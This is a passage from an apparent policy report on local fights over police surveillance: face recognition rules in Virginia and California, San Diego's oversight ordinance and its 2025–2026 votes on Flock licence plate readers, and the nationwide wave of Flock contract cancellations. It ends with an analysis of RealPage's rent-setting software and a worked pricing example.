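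Senator Scott Surovell sponsored the 2022 law that replaced it. He argued that legislators had not properly discussed McDougle's amendments, and he compared unease about face recognition to past distrust of radar speed guns. Besides setting the accuracy standard already described, the law let police use face recognition only for listed purposes, such as identifying dead bodies, finding missing people and clearing suspects, and required them to document each use. McDougle thought police should also need a warrant. People who wanted a ban lost, but police faced more rules than they had before 2021.

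In 2019, California's legislature passed a three-year moratorium on face recognition with police body cameras, and an attempt to renew it failed by two votes. Assembly member Phil Ting, a sponsor of the original law, said in 2023 that this left the state with "no safeguards" on such use.

### Are a broad coalition and proof of harm enough?

Detroit had both and still kept its software, so they are not enough. New Orleans is more informative about what else matters, because the same coalition won there in 2020, lost in 2022 and won again in 2025. The coalition had not shrunk before its 2022 defeat, as far as the record shows, and it had national allies that year. But the crime rate, the council's membership and the recent conduct of the police had all changed. Half a dozen votes are too few to separate those influences, but they suggest that campaigners control only some of what decides a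 vote.

Revelations of secret police use also seem to have helped coalitions more than wrongful arrests did. Before the 2020 ban in New Orleans, Virginia's 2021 law and the withdrawal of the 2025 ordinance, the public had learned that police were using face recognition without elected officials' knowledge or approval. Such secrecy embarrasses the officials who vote on restrictions. A wrongful arrest is a graver harm, but police can respond by promising a second check, as Craig did in Detroit. The effect of a scandal also seems to fade, since the New Orleans ban lasted 19 months and Virginia's about a year.

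Councils may also find it harder to give up a tool they have paid for. In 2020 New Orleans had no system of its own, whereas Detroit had a three-year-old contract and businesses that had invested in cameras. Portland's council avoided this problem by acting before many shops bought the technology. Detroit's contract needed a majority to continue, which favored its opponents, but they still lost.

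Campaigners who lose at a council can sometimes get rules from a court instead. Williams didn't need a majority to get his settlement, and no later council can repeal it by an ordinary vote. But the court agreed to enforce it for only four years, until 2028.

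## San Diego, 2019–2026: one coalition through several rounds

San Diego's dispute over surveillance began with a plan to save energy. In 2016 the city council unanimously approved a $30 million partnership with General Electric to refit thousands of streetlights. *How San Diego Built a Surveillance Apparatus Under the Guise of "Sustainability"*, published in *In These Times*, reports that the council expected efficient bulbs, and sensors that would supply public data on weather, traffic and parking.

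The sensors included cameras, but the resolution didn't mention them and no council member asked about them before the vote. Four council offices later told La Prensa San Diego that staff had not mentioned cameras in their briefings. According to Tech Policy Press, a close reader of the contract could have seen that video was likely and that the vendor would own all the "processed data".

Police seem to have first used the footage in a 2018 murder investigation. Most residents learned about the filming from news reports in 2019, and two councilmen who had voted for the project told Voice of San Diego that they hadn't known police had access. That August, privacy groups asked for legal protections and warned of hacking and internal abuse, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *As San Diego increases use of streetlamp cameras, ACLU raises surveillance concerns* (2019). City officials replied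 that the lights were not for surveillance, but the uses they described, collecting traffic data and helping police find footage after a crime, were roughly what the critics objected to.

The city switched off the network in 2020 amid protests. By then detectives had obtained footage 322 times, and the San Diego Police Department says they found it critical or helpful in 185 of those cases.

### Who joined

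In 2019 the local branch of the Council on American-Islamic Relations (CAIR) and a handful of other civil rights and community leaders formed the Anti-Surveillance Coalition. They asked the city to stop using the streetlights until the public had helped write a policy, and to release records of past use, according to Religion News Service (2019). CAIR then joined a larger alliance, the TRUST SD (Transparent and Responsible Use of Surveillance Technology) Coalition. The Partnership for the Advancement of New Americans (PANA), a leading member that works with refugees, says the coalition formed in response to the secretive use of the streetlights and then took on all surveillance technology.

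The members that Van Dehy, Relaford and Aden (2023) listed in *Smart Streetlights & Automated License Plate Readers (ALPR)*, their presentation for the coalition, included:

- Immigrant and Muslim organizations: Al Otro Lado, which gives migrants legal help, CAIR San Diego, the Islamic Center of San Diego and Majdal, an Arab community center.
- Asian American groups: Anakbayan San Diego and the Asian Solidarity Collective.
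- Civil rights, youth and community groups: Black Lives Matter San Diego, Community Advocates for Just and Moral Governance, Alliance San Diego, the AJA Project, Generation Justice and Homie UP.
- Political and labor groups: the Democratic Socialists of America, two Indivisible chapters, Activist San Diego and the Employee Rights Center.

The three presenters came from PANA, the Tech Workers Coalition and Showing Up for Racial Justice. The ACLU had led San Francisco's coalition, but many members of San Diego's represented people with an immediate reason to fear that local camera records would reach immigration agents. The presentation linked to an EFF article about a California sheriff who had shared license plate data with those agents. Such sharing came to dominate the city's debate two years later.

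### An ordinance that took three years

PANA says the coalition wrote its own surveillance oversight ordinance, though EFF notes that it resembled those other cities had adopted from the ACLU's national campaign. Besides requiring the usual disclosure and council vote, the San Diego law created a Privacy Advisory Board to review each technology before the council did. Police then had to publish a yearly report on each technology, covering which outsiders received its data and on what legal grounds, and what residents had complained about. Every year the board had to consider whether the benefits outweighed the costs, whether civil rights were protected, and whether use should continue, change or stop.

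The council adopted the law in August 2022, about three years after the streetlights became a public issue. DSA San Diego, the local Democratic Socialists, said the coalition had worked on the text for two years. It also complained that the police union had won amendments exempting technology that federal investigators bring into the city. The exemption limited what the city could learn about federal agencies' tools. The bigger problem came later, when federal agents searched the city's own database.

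Compliance was slow. The city decided that the law covered more than 300 items, including key-card systems that only its own employees used. The first approval, for new streetlight cameras, took nearly eight months. In January 2024, at Mayor Todd Gloria's urging, the council voted 6–2 to narrow the ordinance (Axios, 2024).

The city had a real problem, since items such as key cards didn't need a public hearing, and the coalition agreed that the city could exempt some items. But the coalition wanted to keep oversight of systems such as ARJIS, a database shared by police agencies across the region, and a PANA representative called the mayor's plan "a broad and dramatic rewrite". Both sides would apparently have accepted a short list of exemptions, but EFF says the council cut many of the transparency provisions.

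### Cameras return, with plate readers

In 2023, police asked to bring back the streetlight cameras, this time with plate readers. In *From the Mayor's Desk*, Gloria (2023) cited a 2022 grand jury report that found no valid privacy concerns. But the Privacy Advisory Board recommended that the council reject the police policy for plate readers because the policy broke the new ordinance and failed to protect residents' rights, according to DSA San Diego. The council still approved the technology that August. In November it approved a five-year agreement with the streetlight company Ubicquia for 500 cameras, with Flock Safety supplying the plate readers.

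The San Diego Police Department's *San Diego Police Get Final Approval to Deploy Smart Streetlight* (2023) announced that smart streetlights were the first technologies authorized under the surveillance ordinance. Campaigners had won the ordinance because of streetlight cameras, but the cameras then received their first proper public approval under it, so police could no longer be accused of acting in secret.

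The plate readers went into service in 2024. Police were supposed to keep the data for 30 days and not share it with other agencies. But outside agencies, including Border Patrol and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), searched it nearly 13,000 times before the department discovered the access and shut it off, according to The Dispute Index's *San Diego plate reader internal affairs searches and shutoff vote* (2026). EFF cited reports that police had also disclosed plate data to federal agencies, and had used the readers and cameras at Comic-Con and Pride without the approval the ordinance required.

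In November 2025 the San Diego Privacy Advisory Board unanimously recommended that the city stop using the license plate readers until police fixed a list of problems. Its *PAB Review and Recommendation* (2025) found that neither Flock nor the police were complying with the ordinance. Nobody at the city appeared to be reviewing Flock's security audits, and the one Flock supplied did not cover privacy. Police reported that the cameras had helped in 11 homicide cases but did not give the year's total, so it was unclear how much difference the cameras made.

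The board also wanted Flock to certify in writing that nobody else had obtained the data. It said the city had no practical way to check this, because the access logs probably covered only San Diego's portion of the servers. A signed statement from the vendor is weak evidence, but it would have given the city something to hold Flock to.

A week later the council's Public Safety Committee voted unanimously to disregard the board. On 4 December the coalition rallied with 63 community, labor, religious and business organizations under the slogan "Restore TRUST, Remove FLOCK!", Tihut Tamrat reported in the Voice & Viewpoint. Five days later the council reviewed 54 police technologies in a nearly six-hour meeting. Hundreds of residents spoke, most against the plate readers, according to KPBS (2025). The council approved 52 of the policies unanimously, the one for streetlight cameras 6–2 and the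 one for plate readers 5–3.

Police made a substantial case for the license plate readers, crediting them with helping in more than 600 investigations, leading to more than 420 arrests and the recovery of $5.8 million in stolen property. Council member Sean Elo-Rivera, a critic, told Tamrat he wouldn't deny that the technology works "if you are watching everyone, all the time". He objected to that surveillance and to Flock, which he called "a proven bad actor". The coalition lost even though it had more allies than in any earlier round, evidence that outsiders had searched the data, and an official finding that police were breaking the ordinance.

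### Eleven months later

On 13 October 2026 council member Stephen Whitburn, who had repeatedly voted for the readers, withdrew his support. KOGO News' *City Council Votes To End Flock Camera Contract* (2026) estimated that his change could give opponents a 5–4 majority. On 21 October the Budget and Government Efficiency Committee voted to end the contract. *Council Takes First Step Toward Canceling Flock Contract* (McWhinney, 2026) reports that the vote was unanimous.

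On 12 November Voice of San Diego reported that internal affairs investigators had used the plate readers in a misconduct case. Two more council members who had voted for the technology in 2025, Raul Campillo and Marni von Wilpert, then turned against it. That gave opponents at least six of the nine votes, enough to override a veto, and Mayor Gloria promised not to veto. On 16 November the council voted unanimously to end authorization for the plate readers, then voted 5–2 to end it for the streetlight cameras.

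Four explanations for the reversal have some evidence behind them.

**Federal access to the data** is the explanation with the best evidence. Whitburn said he still believed "our police department uses them responsibly", and blamed ICE and the Trump administration for the fear the cameras caused. The day after the 2025 vote, Council President Joe LaCava and his deputy Kent Lee had asked police to look for other plate reader vendors. Their memo, *Status of the Agreement between the City of San Diego and Ubicquia* (LaCava and Lee, 2025), cited a "significant shift at the federal level". But the public already knew about outsiders' searches before that vote, and a council majority approved the readers anyway. Residents' greater fear of the federal government seems to be what changed for Whitburn.

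**The internal affairs searches** influenced Campillo and von Wilpert. The department had accused an officer of a sexual relationship with a woman he met on a domestic violence call. Its investigators searched license plate reader data for his car and hers to see whether they had been near each other, and found nothing. Some early coverage wrongly suggested that the officer himself had tracked a domestic violence victim. The department said that its policy allowed such searches and that internal affairs had used the readers in six investigations.

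That defense probably made things worse. The department could have disciplined an officer who broke the rules, but here the rules had let investigators look up the movements of a woman who had called the police for help. Even the police union objected to the searches, on its members' behalf. Campillo, a former prosecutor, said the searches called "the entire program into question", according to La Prensa San Diego's *Campillo Withdraws Support for SDPD Flock Cameras* (2026). By then Whitburn had probably given opponents a majority, so the scandal added protection against a veto.

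Money was probably a minor reason. EFF put the program's cost at more than $3.5 million in a year, and a budget committee handled the proposal to end the contract. But the readers came in a package with the streetlight cameras, so removing the readers alone would have saved nothing, according to OB Rag's *Split City Council Votes to Keep Surveillance Camera Network* (2025). Whitburn and Campillo cited fear and trust when they explained why they had changed their minds.

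**Elections** may have influenced Campillo's change of sides, but the public evidence is only circumstantial. He won re-election in 2024, so his seat was not on the ballot in November 2026. However, he is a front-runner for mayor in 2028 and may have to compete with Elo-Rivera, who opposed Flock well before Campillo did. A candidate in that position would have reason to change sides even without a scandal.

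The unanimous vote probably overstates how many members had changed their minds about the technology, because with six votes against the readers and no veto coming, the remaining supporters could not have kept them in use. According to the ACLU's *How to Fight Deployment of Flock* (2026), more than 55 other places had ended Flock contracts within a year by July, so San Diego's decision was no longer unusual.

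### What the ordinance was worth to the coalition

The ordinance helped the coalition most by requiring the council to vote again each year. The agreement with Ubicquia would have run until about 2028, and without the yearly review, opponents who lost in December 2025 would have had to persuade a council member to reopen a signed contract. Because a vote was already due within a year, when the internal affairs story broke LaCava could move the item up from December. The council had strengthened the review in its 2026 budget by making continued use of the readers depend on approval of the annual report, according to Inside San Diego's *City Council to Hold Annual Review of Highly Effective License Plate Reader*. San Francisco's police, by contrast, can still cite a 2023 approval to defend how long they keep plate data.

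The ordinance also gave the coalition useful information. In April 2026 its members took the police department's annual reports to the board and went through them tool by tool. The TRUST SD Coalition's *2026 Community Review Regarding the SDPD 2025 Annual Surveillance Report* (2026) noted that police had used Callyo, software for covert phone work, 40,210 times in 2025, and asked why San Diego did not require a warrant for it. A group campaigning only for a ban on plate readers would not have had this figure or an official body to present it to.

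Reporters, however, made the two disclosures that did most to change the politics. Voice of San Diego helped expose police use of the streetlights in 2019 and revealed the internal affairs searches in 2026. The board could only advise, and the council overrode it on plate readers in 2023 and 2025, but the board's findings gave opponents an official source to quote.

Campaigners had to spend years drafting the law, defend it against amendments within 18 months, and then attend hearings on technologies the council was always going to approve. Plate readers recorded drivers for more than two years while the process ran. The city employed no professional privacy staff, so police staff without privacy training handled compliance. Police could also decide that a product fell outside the law. In December 2025, while the council was debating Flock, they signed for Nova, another Flock platform, without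 review and said it was exempt, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

A ban on plate readers would have prevented most of this, but it would have needed a majority in a council that approved 500 of the cameras in 2023. In the 2026 vote, the council withdrew its authorization without banning the technology. Flock's cameras are due to come down by 1 February 2027 (Ludy, 2026, *San Diego begins process to remove Flock license plate cameras*). Police can return with a different vendor, as LaCava and Lee suggested in 2025, but they would have to take the new system through the board and the council first.

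## Licence plate readers, 2025–2026: cancelling contracts city by city

By the time San Diego's council voted against its plate readers in November 2026, more than 280 other local governments had cancelled theirs in under two years. Many were small towns and rural counties where a few weeks of complaints from residents were enough to end the contract. Nearly all had bought from one company, Flock Safety of Atlanta, and much of the argument was about who else could search the cameras' records.

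### How a local purchase became a national search tool

Flock's roadside cameras photograph the back of each passing car. Software reads the plate and notes the make, model and colour, so police can look for a grey pickup truck without knowing its plate number. The software also compares each plate with lists of wanted vehicles, including the FBI's, and alerts officers to a match. Although a plate reader could then discard the image, Flock stores it whether or not anyone is looking for the car. Until August 2026, the default was to keep it for 30 days.

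Customers can also open their records to other agencies, whether a few neighbours, a whole state or Flock's entire national network. A village that rents a few cameras can then search scans from thousands of other places, and police in those places can search the village's. By August 2026, Flock had more than 120,000 cameras in 49 states, scanning some 20 billion vehicles a month, according to *Flock is going from the center of the surveillance debate* (Gioino, 2026). The ACLU says many departments use the cameras simply because other police in their region do.

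Police could often get around city bans on face recognition by using another agency's system. Flock's cameras created the opposite problem, because outsiders could use a city's own cameras in ways its council had never approved. Flock told NPR that each customer has "sole authority" over sharing. But Michigan Public's *Why some cities are ditching their Flock license plate readers* (2026) reports that many officials found out only afterwards how widely they were sharing. Syracuse inadvertently left its records open to the national network, and outsiders searched them 4.4 million times in a year. In Mountain View, California, a statewide search feature had been on for 29 of 30 cameras since they were installed. Over more than a year, 250 agencies used it for about 600,000 unauthorized searches, according to the Berkeley Police Accountability Board (2026).

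Federal access did the most damage to Flock's reputation. Its chief executive, Garrett Langley, had denied that the company had federal contracts. In August 2025 Flock admitted to a Denver television station that it had run a pilot program with Customs and Border Protection, and it later acknowledged another with Homeland Security Investigations. It ended both pilots and barred federal agencies from its state and national searches.

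Federal agents could still ask a local officer to run a search for them. When Berkeley's police audited their records in July 2025, they found that outside agencies had entered "ICE" and "CBP" as search terms. Flock responded that October by blocking such terms where state law forbids the searches, and later made officers choose an offense from a menu. Susie O'Hara, a council member in Santa Cruz, California, pointed out that an officer could choose a more palatable offense.

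### From Austin to August 2026

Austin, Texas, let its Flock contract expire in June 2025 after more than 30 community groups campaigned against it. EFF credits that decision with inspiring organizers across the state. In August 2025, auditors for the Illinois Secretary of State found that Flock had broken state law by giving federal immigration authorities access to plate data, and Evanston used the finding to end its contract for 19 cameras.

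Flock then made things worse for itself by putting Evanston's cameras back up without permission. The city sent a cease-and-desist letter and wrapped the cameras in black plastic. The last two came down in March 2026, seven months after the termination. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, which had paused its program and removed its cameras, Flock's technicians installed two new ones without telling the city. Cambridge called this a "material breach of our trust" and cancelled the contract.

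NPR reported in February 2026 that at least 30 places had switched off their cameras or cancelled their contracts since the start of 2025, most prominently liberal college towns. Much of this had happened in the previous three months, as the Trump administration stepped up immigration enforcement. The same month, Amazon's doorbell-camera company, Ring, cut ties with Flock after a backlash against its Super Bowl advertisement about finding lost dogs. *Cities join Amazon in cutting ties with license-plate reader Flock* (Gioino, 2026) linked several cities' decisions to the episode, though Flock had nothing to do with the advertisement. One of those cities, Flagstaff, Arizona, had already voted to cancel in December.

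Los Angeles, whose police department was among Flock's largest government customers, let its agreement lapse in July. The department objected to the contract's terms on data ownership. The city's inspector general had also found that police investigated 161 car owners over two months because Flock had wrongly flagged their vehicles as stolen, according to The Record's *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact* (2026).

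On 2 August The Washington Post reported that police departments or prosecutors had accused at least 50 officers of misusing plate readers, 46 of them with Flock's system. In 26 cases the targets were wives, girlfriends, former partners, former partners' new partners, or women the officers wanted to meet. About 90 cities and counties ended contracts in August, four times as many as in July.

### The governors of Texas and Florida

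Until then, state governments had mostly entered these disputes to weaken or override local restrictions. At the end of August, two Republican governors sided with the campaigners. On 28 August, Greg Abbott of Texas barred state agencies from spending public money on Flock cameras, shortly before the Texas Tribune revealed that one agency had quietly spent $30 million from a car insurance tax on them. On 31 August, Florida's transportation department banned all plate readers from state highways and revoked their permits, days after Governor Ron DeSantis said that where people drive is "none of the government's damn business".

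Neither governor banned plate readers. Texas cities could still buy them with their own money, and Florida cities could still put them on their own streets. But many local governments gave up on them after losing state money or the use of state land. In Texas, Plano disabled its cameras after Abbott's order, and Stephens County dropped its plan to install any. In Florida, Leon, Wakulla, Franklin and Liberty counties ended their contracts after the state revoked the permits.

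Those cancellations show what a governor can do, but they are much weaker evidence about local organizing. It is hard to credit the governors with the August surge, though, because neither acted until the month was nearly over. They were more likely responding to the same public anger as the councils, in a year when the cameras had become a midterm election issue.

### How many cancellations

At least five organizations have published totals, which differ by a factor of five. Secure Justice, the Oakland group run by Brian Hofer, keeps one of the longest-running lists. The Institute for Justice (2026), the libertarian law firm that opposed live face recognition in New Orleans, launched a database in August. DeFlock, which began as a website for mapping cameras, also keeps a tally. The ACLU gave a figure in its June guide for campaigners, and the San Francisco Standard, a news outlet, made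 its own count.

| Who counted | Period | What they counted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACLU | The year to June 2026 | Localities that ended Flock contracts | More than 55 |
| San Francisco Standard | August 2021 to May 2026 | Flock contracts terminated | 82 |
| DeFlock | January 2025 to 26 August 2026 | Flock contracts cancelled, allowed to lapse or rejected, and cameras switched off | More than 90 |
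| Secure Justice | 2021 to about the end of August 2026 | Flock agreements terminated, suspended or not renewed, including by sheriffs and institutions | 214 |
| Institute for Justice | January 2025 to 22 October 2026 | Contracts with any plate reader company cancelled or not renewed; no pauses or changes of vendor | 284 |

The Secure Justice and San Francisco Standard lists differ mostly because the Standard's stops in May. TechSpot (2026) reported that 165 of Secure Justice's 214 cases came in 2026, which leaves 49 from earlier years, close to the Standard's 43. About 90 of the 165 came in August and 22 in July, so about 53 came in the first half of the year. That fits well with the Standard's 39 from January to May.

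DeFlock's total is harder to explain because its definition is the broadest, including rejections and cameras merely switched off, yet it had fewer cases by late August than Secure Justice counted for 2026 alone. Its volunteers may have fallen behind in recording cases. Axios' *Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras* also gives a DeFlock tally of 23 since July, while the Washington Examiner's *Flock sees controversial camera contracts canceled in 23 states* (2026) reports about 23 city council votes since January. The Examiner's figure can't be complete if the Standard had already found 39 terminated contracts by May.

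The Institute for Justice's total is the latest and strictest, but it is slightly too high because it counts both Newburgh, New York, and Newport, Kentucky, twice. It also predates San Diego's vote. The 284 is about one in twenty of the 6,000 communities that Flock says it serves.

### Why left and right both objected

On 26 August, Democratic-leaning Tempe, Arizona, turned off its cameras, and three hours later Republican-leaning Cave Creek did the same. That day Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an investigation of Flock, and Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont promised legislation against the company.

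Opponents objected to the cameras for different reasons. Many on the left objected mainly to their use in immigration enforcement, and then to a Texas sheriff's office using the network to search for a woman who'd had an abortion. Gun owners could point to federal agents who used plate readers to identify people at a gun show. Wrongful stops could happen to anyone. In June 2026 a Flock camera in Minnesota read the plate 3410 DTM as 34 DTM, and four police vehicles boxed in a motoring journalist and his wife. Young Americans for Liberty, a libertarian student group, put that case on its campaign page beside the Post's findings about stalking.

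The stalking cases were probably the hardest for police to answer, since no department could defend them as crime-fighting. They also gave cities local examples of a national problem. In Reynoldsburg, Ohio, investigators found that an officer had used the cameras more than 40 times to track a former domestic partner. Two officers resigned, and in September the mayor ended the contract.

The reasons officials gave partly followed local politics. According to the Institute for Justice's database, officials in Edmonds and Lynnwood, near Seattle, and in South Tucson, Arizona, were concerned about federal access. Officials in Fort Mitchell, Kentucky, and Pinal County, Arizona, cited the Fourth Amendment.

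The opponents weren't one advocacy coalition by Sabatier's definition, because they didn't share a set of beliefs and many of them never worked together. The Institute for Justice wants courts to require a warrant before police search plate data, while DeFlock wants the cameras removed. A bill from the Republican representatives Thomas Massie and Lauren Boebert would forbid the government to build profiles of people's travel without a warrant but would still let police keep the cameras. People who disagree about these goals can still vote to cancel the same contract without agreeing on what the law should say. Legislation and lawsuits, which require that agreement, went more slowly. A federal court upheld the cameras in Norfolk, Virginia, and the Institute for Justice said in January 2026 that residents would appeal.

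### Santa Cruz and Lago Vista

Santa Cruz, which had only eight cameras, learned in 2025 that Flock had shared the city's records with the national network without its officials' knowledge, although California forbids sending plate data to federal or out-of-state agencies. The city's audits then found other California departments running what looked like immigration searches. On 7 January 2026 an ICE agent killed Renee Macklin Good in Minneapolis. O'Hara had already lost patience with Flock, and she told NPR that the killing convinced her the city should leave the system. On 13 January the council voted 6–1 to leave, less than two years after the program began.

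Lago Vista, a small city near Austin, voted for Donald Trump by 20 points in 2024. After residents spoke against the cameras, its council unanimously ended its contract with Flock in August 2026. Hays County, San Marcos and Sunset Valley, all near Austin, had already dropped Flock, and Pflugerville did so the same month.

Conservative Texans tended to talk about government power in general rather than one administration's use of it. When commissioners in Hood County, southwest of Fort Worth, voted to remove their cameras, a constable named John Shirley covered them in the meantime. "Mass surveillance isn't how we do things here," he wrote in a post quoted in The Signal's *Growing number of cities getting rid of flock cameras* (2026). A Santa Cruz resident could have written that sentence, but Shirley's objection might last longer. He opposed any permanent, warrantless tracking, whereas someone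 who fears this administration's deportations may accept plate readers under the next one.

### Maps, logs and renewal dates

Will Freeman, a programmer in Colorado, built DeFlock, a website where people can map licence plate readers. When 404 Media wrote about the site in 2024, users had reported about 1,700 cameras in the United States. By February 2026 the map showed more than 76,000. It let residents see how many cameras they drove past, often on roads where nobody had consulted them about installing any.

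Campaigners got their evidence from search logs. In Pflugerville, a resident named Sam Aly requested the logs under the Texas public records law. They showed that hundreds of outside agencies had searched the city's cameras a total of 1.6 million times (Petrovich, 2026, *Pflugerville Kills Flock Camera Deal After 1.6 Million Outside Searches Surface*). The city manager had the lenses covered before the council voted unanimously to cancel the contract. Flock's product makes this tactic unusually easy because it records who searched and the reason they gave. Campaigners against face recognition in San Francisco and New Orleans had to piece together similar evidence from scattered emails.

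EFF, which calls the right to refuse a purchase local democracy's "most underutilized tool", also told organizers to learn when a contract expires. A contract may renew automatically if the council does nothing, so Tompkins County, New York, voted 12–1 to cancel before that happened. In Fort Wayne, Indiana, the contract came up for renewal in the summer of 2026, and the council voted 8–0 to end it after weeks of study and public comment (Green, 2026, *Fort Wayne City Council rejects Flock camera contract*). Leaving early can be expensive. Lebanon, Ohio, faced a possible $60,000 bill for the last year of its agreement, and its council rejected a motion to terminate and only paused the program.

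Whoever can sign the contract can usually end it, and often that isn't the council. In Binghamton, New York, the authority belonged to the mayor, so the council could only pass a resolution urging him to act, according to the student newspaper there, Pipe Dream (2026). Elsewhere this made cancelling easier. Dozens of police chiefs and sheriffs cancelled on their own, some while still defending the cameras. The chief in Martinsville, Virginia, said, "we just can't convince the public to trust the Flock system."

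Campaigners disagreed about whether to accept a compromise. EFF's account of 2025 praises groups that refused to discuss better policies and demanded no cameras. The ACLU's guide, published on 30 June 2026, starts from the same demand but adds terms to fight for where campaigners can't win a ban, with suggested contract wording for each. Under these terms, police would delete scans quickly, on the model of New Hampshire's law, which gives them three minutes unless the plate is connected to a crime. Only the local department would search the data, and the cameras would check plates only against lists made by that department.

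The ACLU's approach is clearly useful in a town where the police have enough votes to keep the cameras. It would also remove most of what Flock sells, since cameras that delete their records after three minutes and share nothing can't supply a national network. Dunwoody, Georgia, tried a milder version. It negotiated its contract, added oversight and kept Flock, according to Mayors Innovation Project's *Cities Are Rethinking Flock Cameras* (2026). Barnstable, Massachusetts, also added safeguards, but decided that they "fell short" and cancelled by a vote of 7–3.

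### Flock's reply

Flock's main defense is that the cameras work. The company says they helped with about a million police investigations in a year and with finding about 10,000 missing people, but "helped" may mean anything from a decisive lead to one search among many. Nobody has shown how many of the cases police would have solved without Flock. Still, plate readers have helped in particular cases, such as when police were looking for the man suspected of the December 2025 shooting at Brown University and found his body. Austin's mayor, Kirk Watson, a Democrat, said in May 2026 that the cameras his city had given up might have led police sooner to three suspects in a shooting spree.

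Tempe's decision shows how little this argument could achieve by August. Its police had solved crimes with the cameras, and its monthly audits had found no misuse. Mayor Corey Woods accepted both points but still concluded that "the risk of misuse is too great".

That month Flock made its largest concessions. It cut the default storage time from 30 days to seven, made its software for detecting misuse mandatory and required officers to enter a case code before searching. It also changed its terms to prohibit stalking and harassment. The detection software and case codes directly address stalking by officers. The shorter storage time protects victims less, since a stalker mostly wants to know where someone is now. DeFlock dismissed the package within days, writing "They are coming down."

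Flock also defended itself to its customers and to councils. In October 2025 Langley emailed police departments that they and the company were under "coordinated attack" from activists who wanted to defund the police. A month earlier he had called DeFlock "terroristic". Jim Williams, the police chief of Staunton, Virginia, replied that local people asking questions was "democracy in action", and the city published the exchange when it announced it was leaving Flock. In Binghamton a company representative spoke at the council's public session in July, but the council still passed its resolution.

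Flock's best evidence that it is winning is its claim that new city partnerships in 2026 have outnumbered nonrenewals by about ten to one, though it won't say how many it has signed. At that ratio, the 165 cases on Secure Justice's list would imply about 1,650 new cities in eight months, which is a lot for a company with 5,000 to 6,000 communities in total. Flock's count of nonrenewals probably leaves out contracts that cities ended early.

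### Broken cameras

Some opponents destroyed or stole cameras, including several around Atlanta. In at least a few places this helped end contracts. The sheriff of St. Louis County, Minnesota, decided not to renew after thieves took half the county's cameras, and King William County, Virginia, cancelled after vandalism. Cave Creek gave the theft of a camera as one of its reasons.

Sabotage also lent support to Langley's description of his critics. Freeman has tried to distance DeFlock from it, telling NPR that the group encourages people to fight surveillance "legally and respectfully". Most of the reasons in the Institute for Justice's database are residents' objections, misuse or cost, so vandalism seems to have decided few cases. Officials who covered cameras with bags weren't committing sabotage, since they were acting for the government that had hired Flock. Dane County, Wisconsin, had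 to cover its cameras because Flock owned them and the county couldn't remove them.

### When a city changes vendor

Denver dropped Flock in February 2026 after an intense campaign, but Breached.Company (2026), a security blog, reports that the city awarded a plate reader contract to Axon in March. The campaign led to limits on how long Axon keeps data and what it shares with federal authorities, though cameras still record Denver drivers. Los Angeles also kept access to plate data from Axon and Motorola when it dropped Flock, according to Fortune (2026), and it was still negotiating with Flock in September.

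The ACLU says both rivals are pursuing business models like Flock's, and WNYC's *As Flock battles public scrutiny, other police surveillance companies see an opening* described how other companies hoped to gain from Flock's troubles. Much of the campaign's message made that easier by blaming Flock rather than plate readers. Michelle Cohen, a commissioner in Hays County, Texas, said her vote was "more about the company's practices versus the technology". This argument won over officials who like plate readers, but it has the same weakness as the accuracy argument against face recognition, because a rival can answer it with a better product.

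Some places blocked or restricted a switch from Flock to another vendor. The council in Albany, California, was offered a smaller Motorola system, with 24 cameras instead of 34 and the police chief's own safeguards. It rejected the contract, with four votes against and one abstention, according to *Flock is out* (Aleksey, 2026). Englewood, Colorado, refused Axon on the day it dropped Flock. Sedona, Arizona, and Bolivar, Missouri, banned plate readers, and El Paso now requires a council vote before anyone installs them again. Knox County, Tennessee, passed an emergency ban on fixed readers and ordered the sheriff's 143 cameras taken down within 30 days. Glenn Jacobs, the outgoing mayor, signed the ban six years after he signed the agreement that let Flock in.

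Each cancellation may also make the next one easier, because Flock's network is worth less with fewer cameras in it. Richmond, Virginia, said it would not renew in 2027 because the tool was "less useful" now that other local governments had left. But cancelling achieves less for a city that leaves before its neighbours. Asheville, North Carolina, cancelled in August, but cameras belonging to other municipalities still record cars inside the city limits.

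## Rent-setting software, 2024–2026: tenants, cities and a lawsuit

While some councils were cancelling plate reader contracts, others were banning landlords from using software that recommends rents. Cities don't buy this software, so they have no contract to cancel and have to pass a law that binds private companies, as Portland, Oregon, did in 2020 with face recognition in shops. By August 2026, fourteen cities and counties had passed such laws on rent-setting software. The largest vendor, RealPage, sued one of those cities and got it to rewrite its law.

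### How shared data can raise rents

RealPage is a Texas company whose clients include landlords with millions of apartments between them. Nine states are suing it under antitrust law. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Announces Court Win in Continuing Antitrust Lawsuit Against RealPage* (2026), the states allege that landlords gave the company private information about rents, discounts and apartments coming onto the market. They also allege that RealPage's software used the pooled data to suggest a price for each apartment, and that the company pushed property managers to accept the suggestions automatically.

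A made-up example shows why pooling might matter. Suppose landlords A and B each own 100 similar apartments in one neighbourhood, charge $2,000 a month and have 95 tenants. If A alone raises its rent to $2,100, eight of its tenants leave, and five of them fill B's empty apartments. If both landlords raise the rent, tenants can't find anything cheaper nearby, and each building loses only two. A's monthly income therefore depends on B:

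| | B charges $2,000 | B charges $2,100 |
|---|---|---|
| A charges $2,000 | $190,000 | $200,000 |
| A charges $2,100 | $182,700 | $195,300 |

A and B each earn more by charging $2,000, whatever the other does. Competition therefore holds both at $2,000, although both would earn more if both charged $2,100. Landlords in a traditional cartel would meet and promise not to undercut each other, but landlords who share software don't need to meet. The vendor can recommend $2,100 to both and see from their data whether either has begun discounting. A's manager only has to trust that B's manager is following the same advice. If both charge $2,100, the 186 remaining tenants each pay $100 more a month, and four more apartments stand empty.

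RealPage replies that it only gives advice, which landlords can reject. Its lawyer Stephen Weissman told ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, that its use of data had led to "lower rents, less vacancies". That is possible, because if both buildings had 20 empty apartments, software with good data might recommend a rent cut sooner than a manager would.

The software's effect on rents depends on what it tries to maximize. A tool that looked for A's best price, taking B's price as given, would recommend $2,000, while one that looked for the best price for both together would recommend $2,100. According to Newsday, the Justice Department's 2024 complaint quoted a RealPage executive who saw "greater good in everybody succeeding" than in landlords competing with one another. The remark suggests the second kind of tool, though it doesn't show how the algorithm worked. The effect also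 depends on how many nearby landlords use the software, because those who don't could undercut those who do.

### From a news investigation to fourteen local laws

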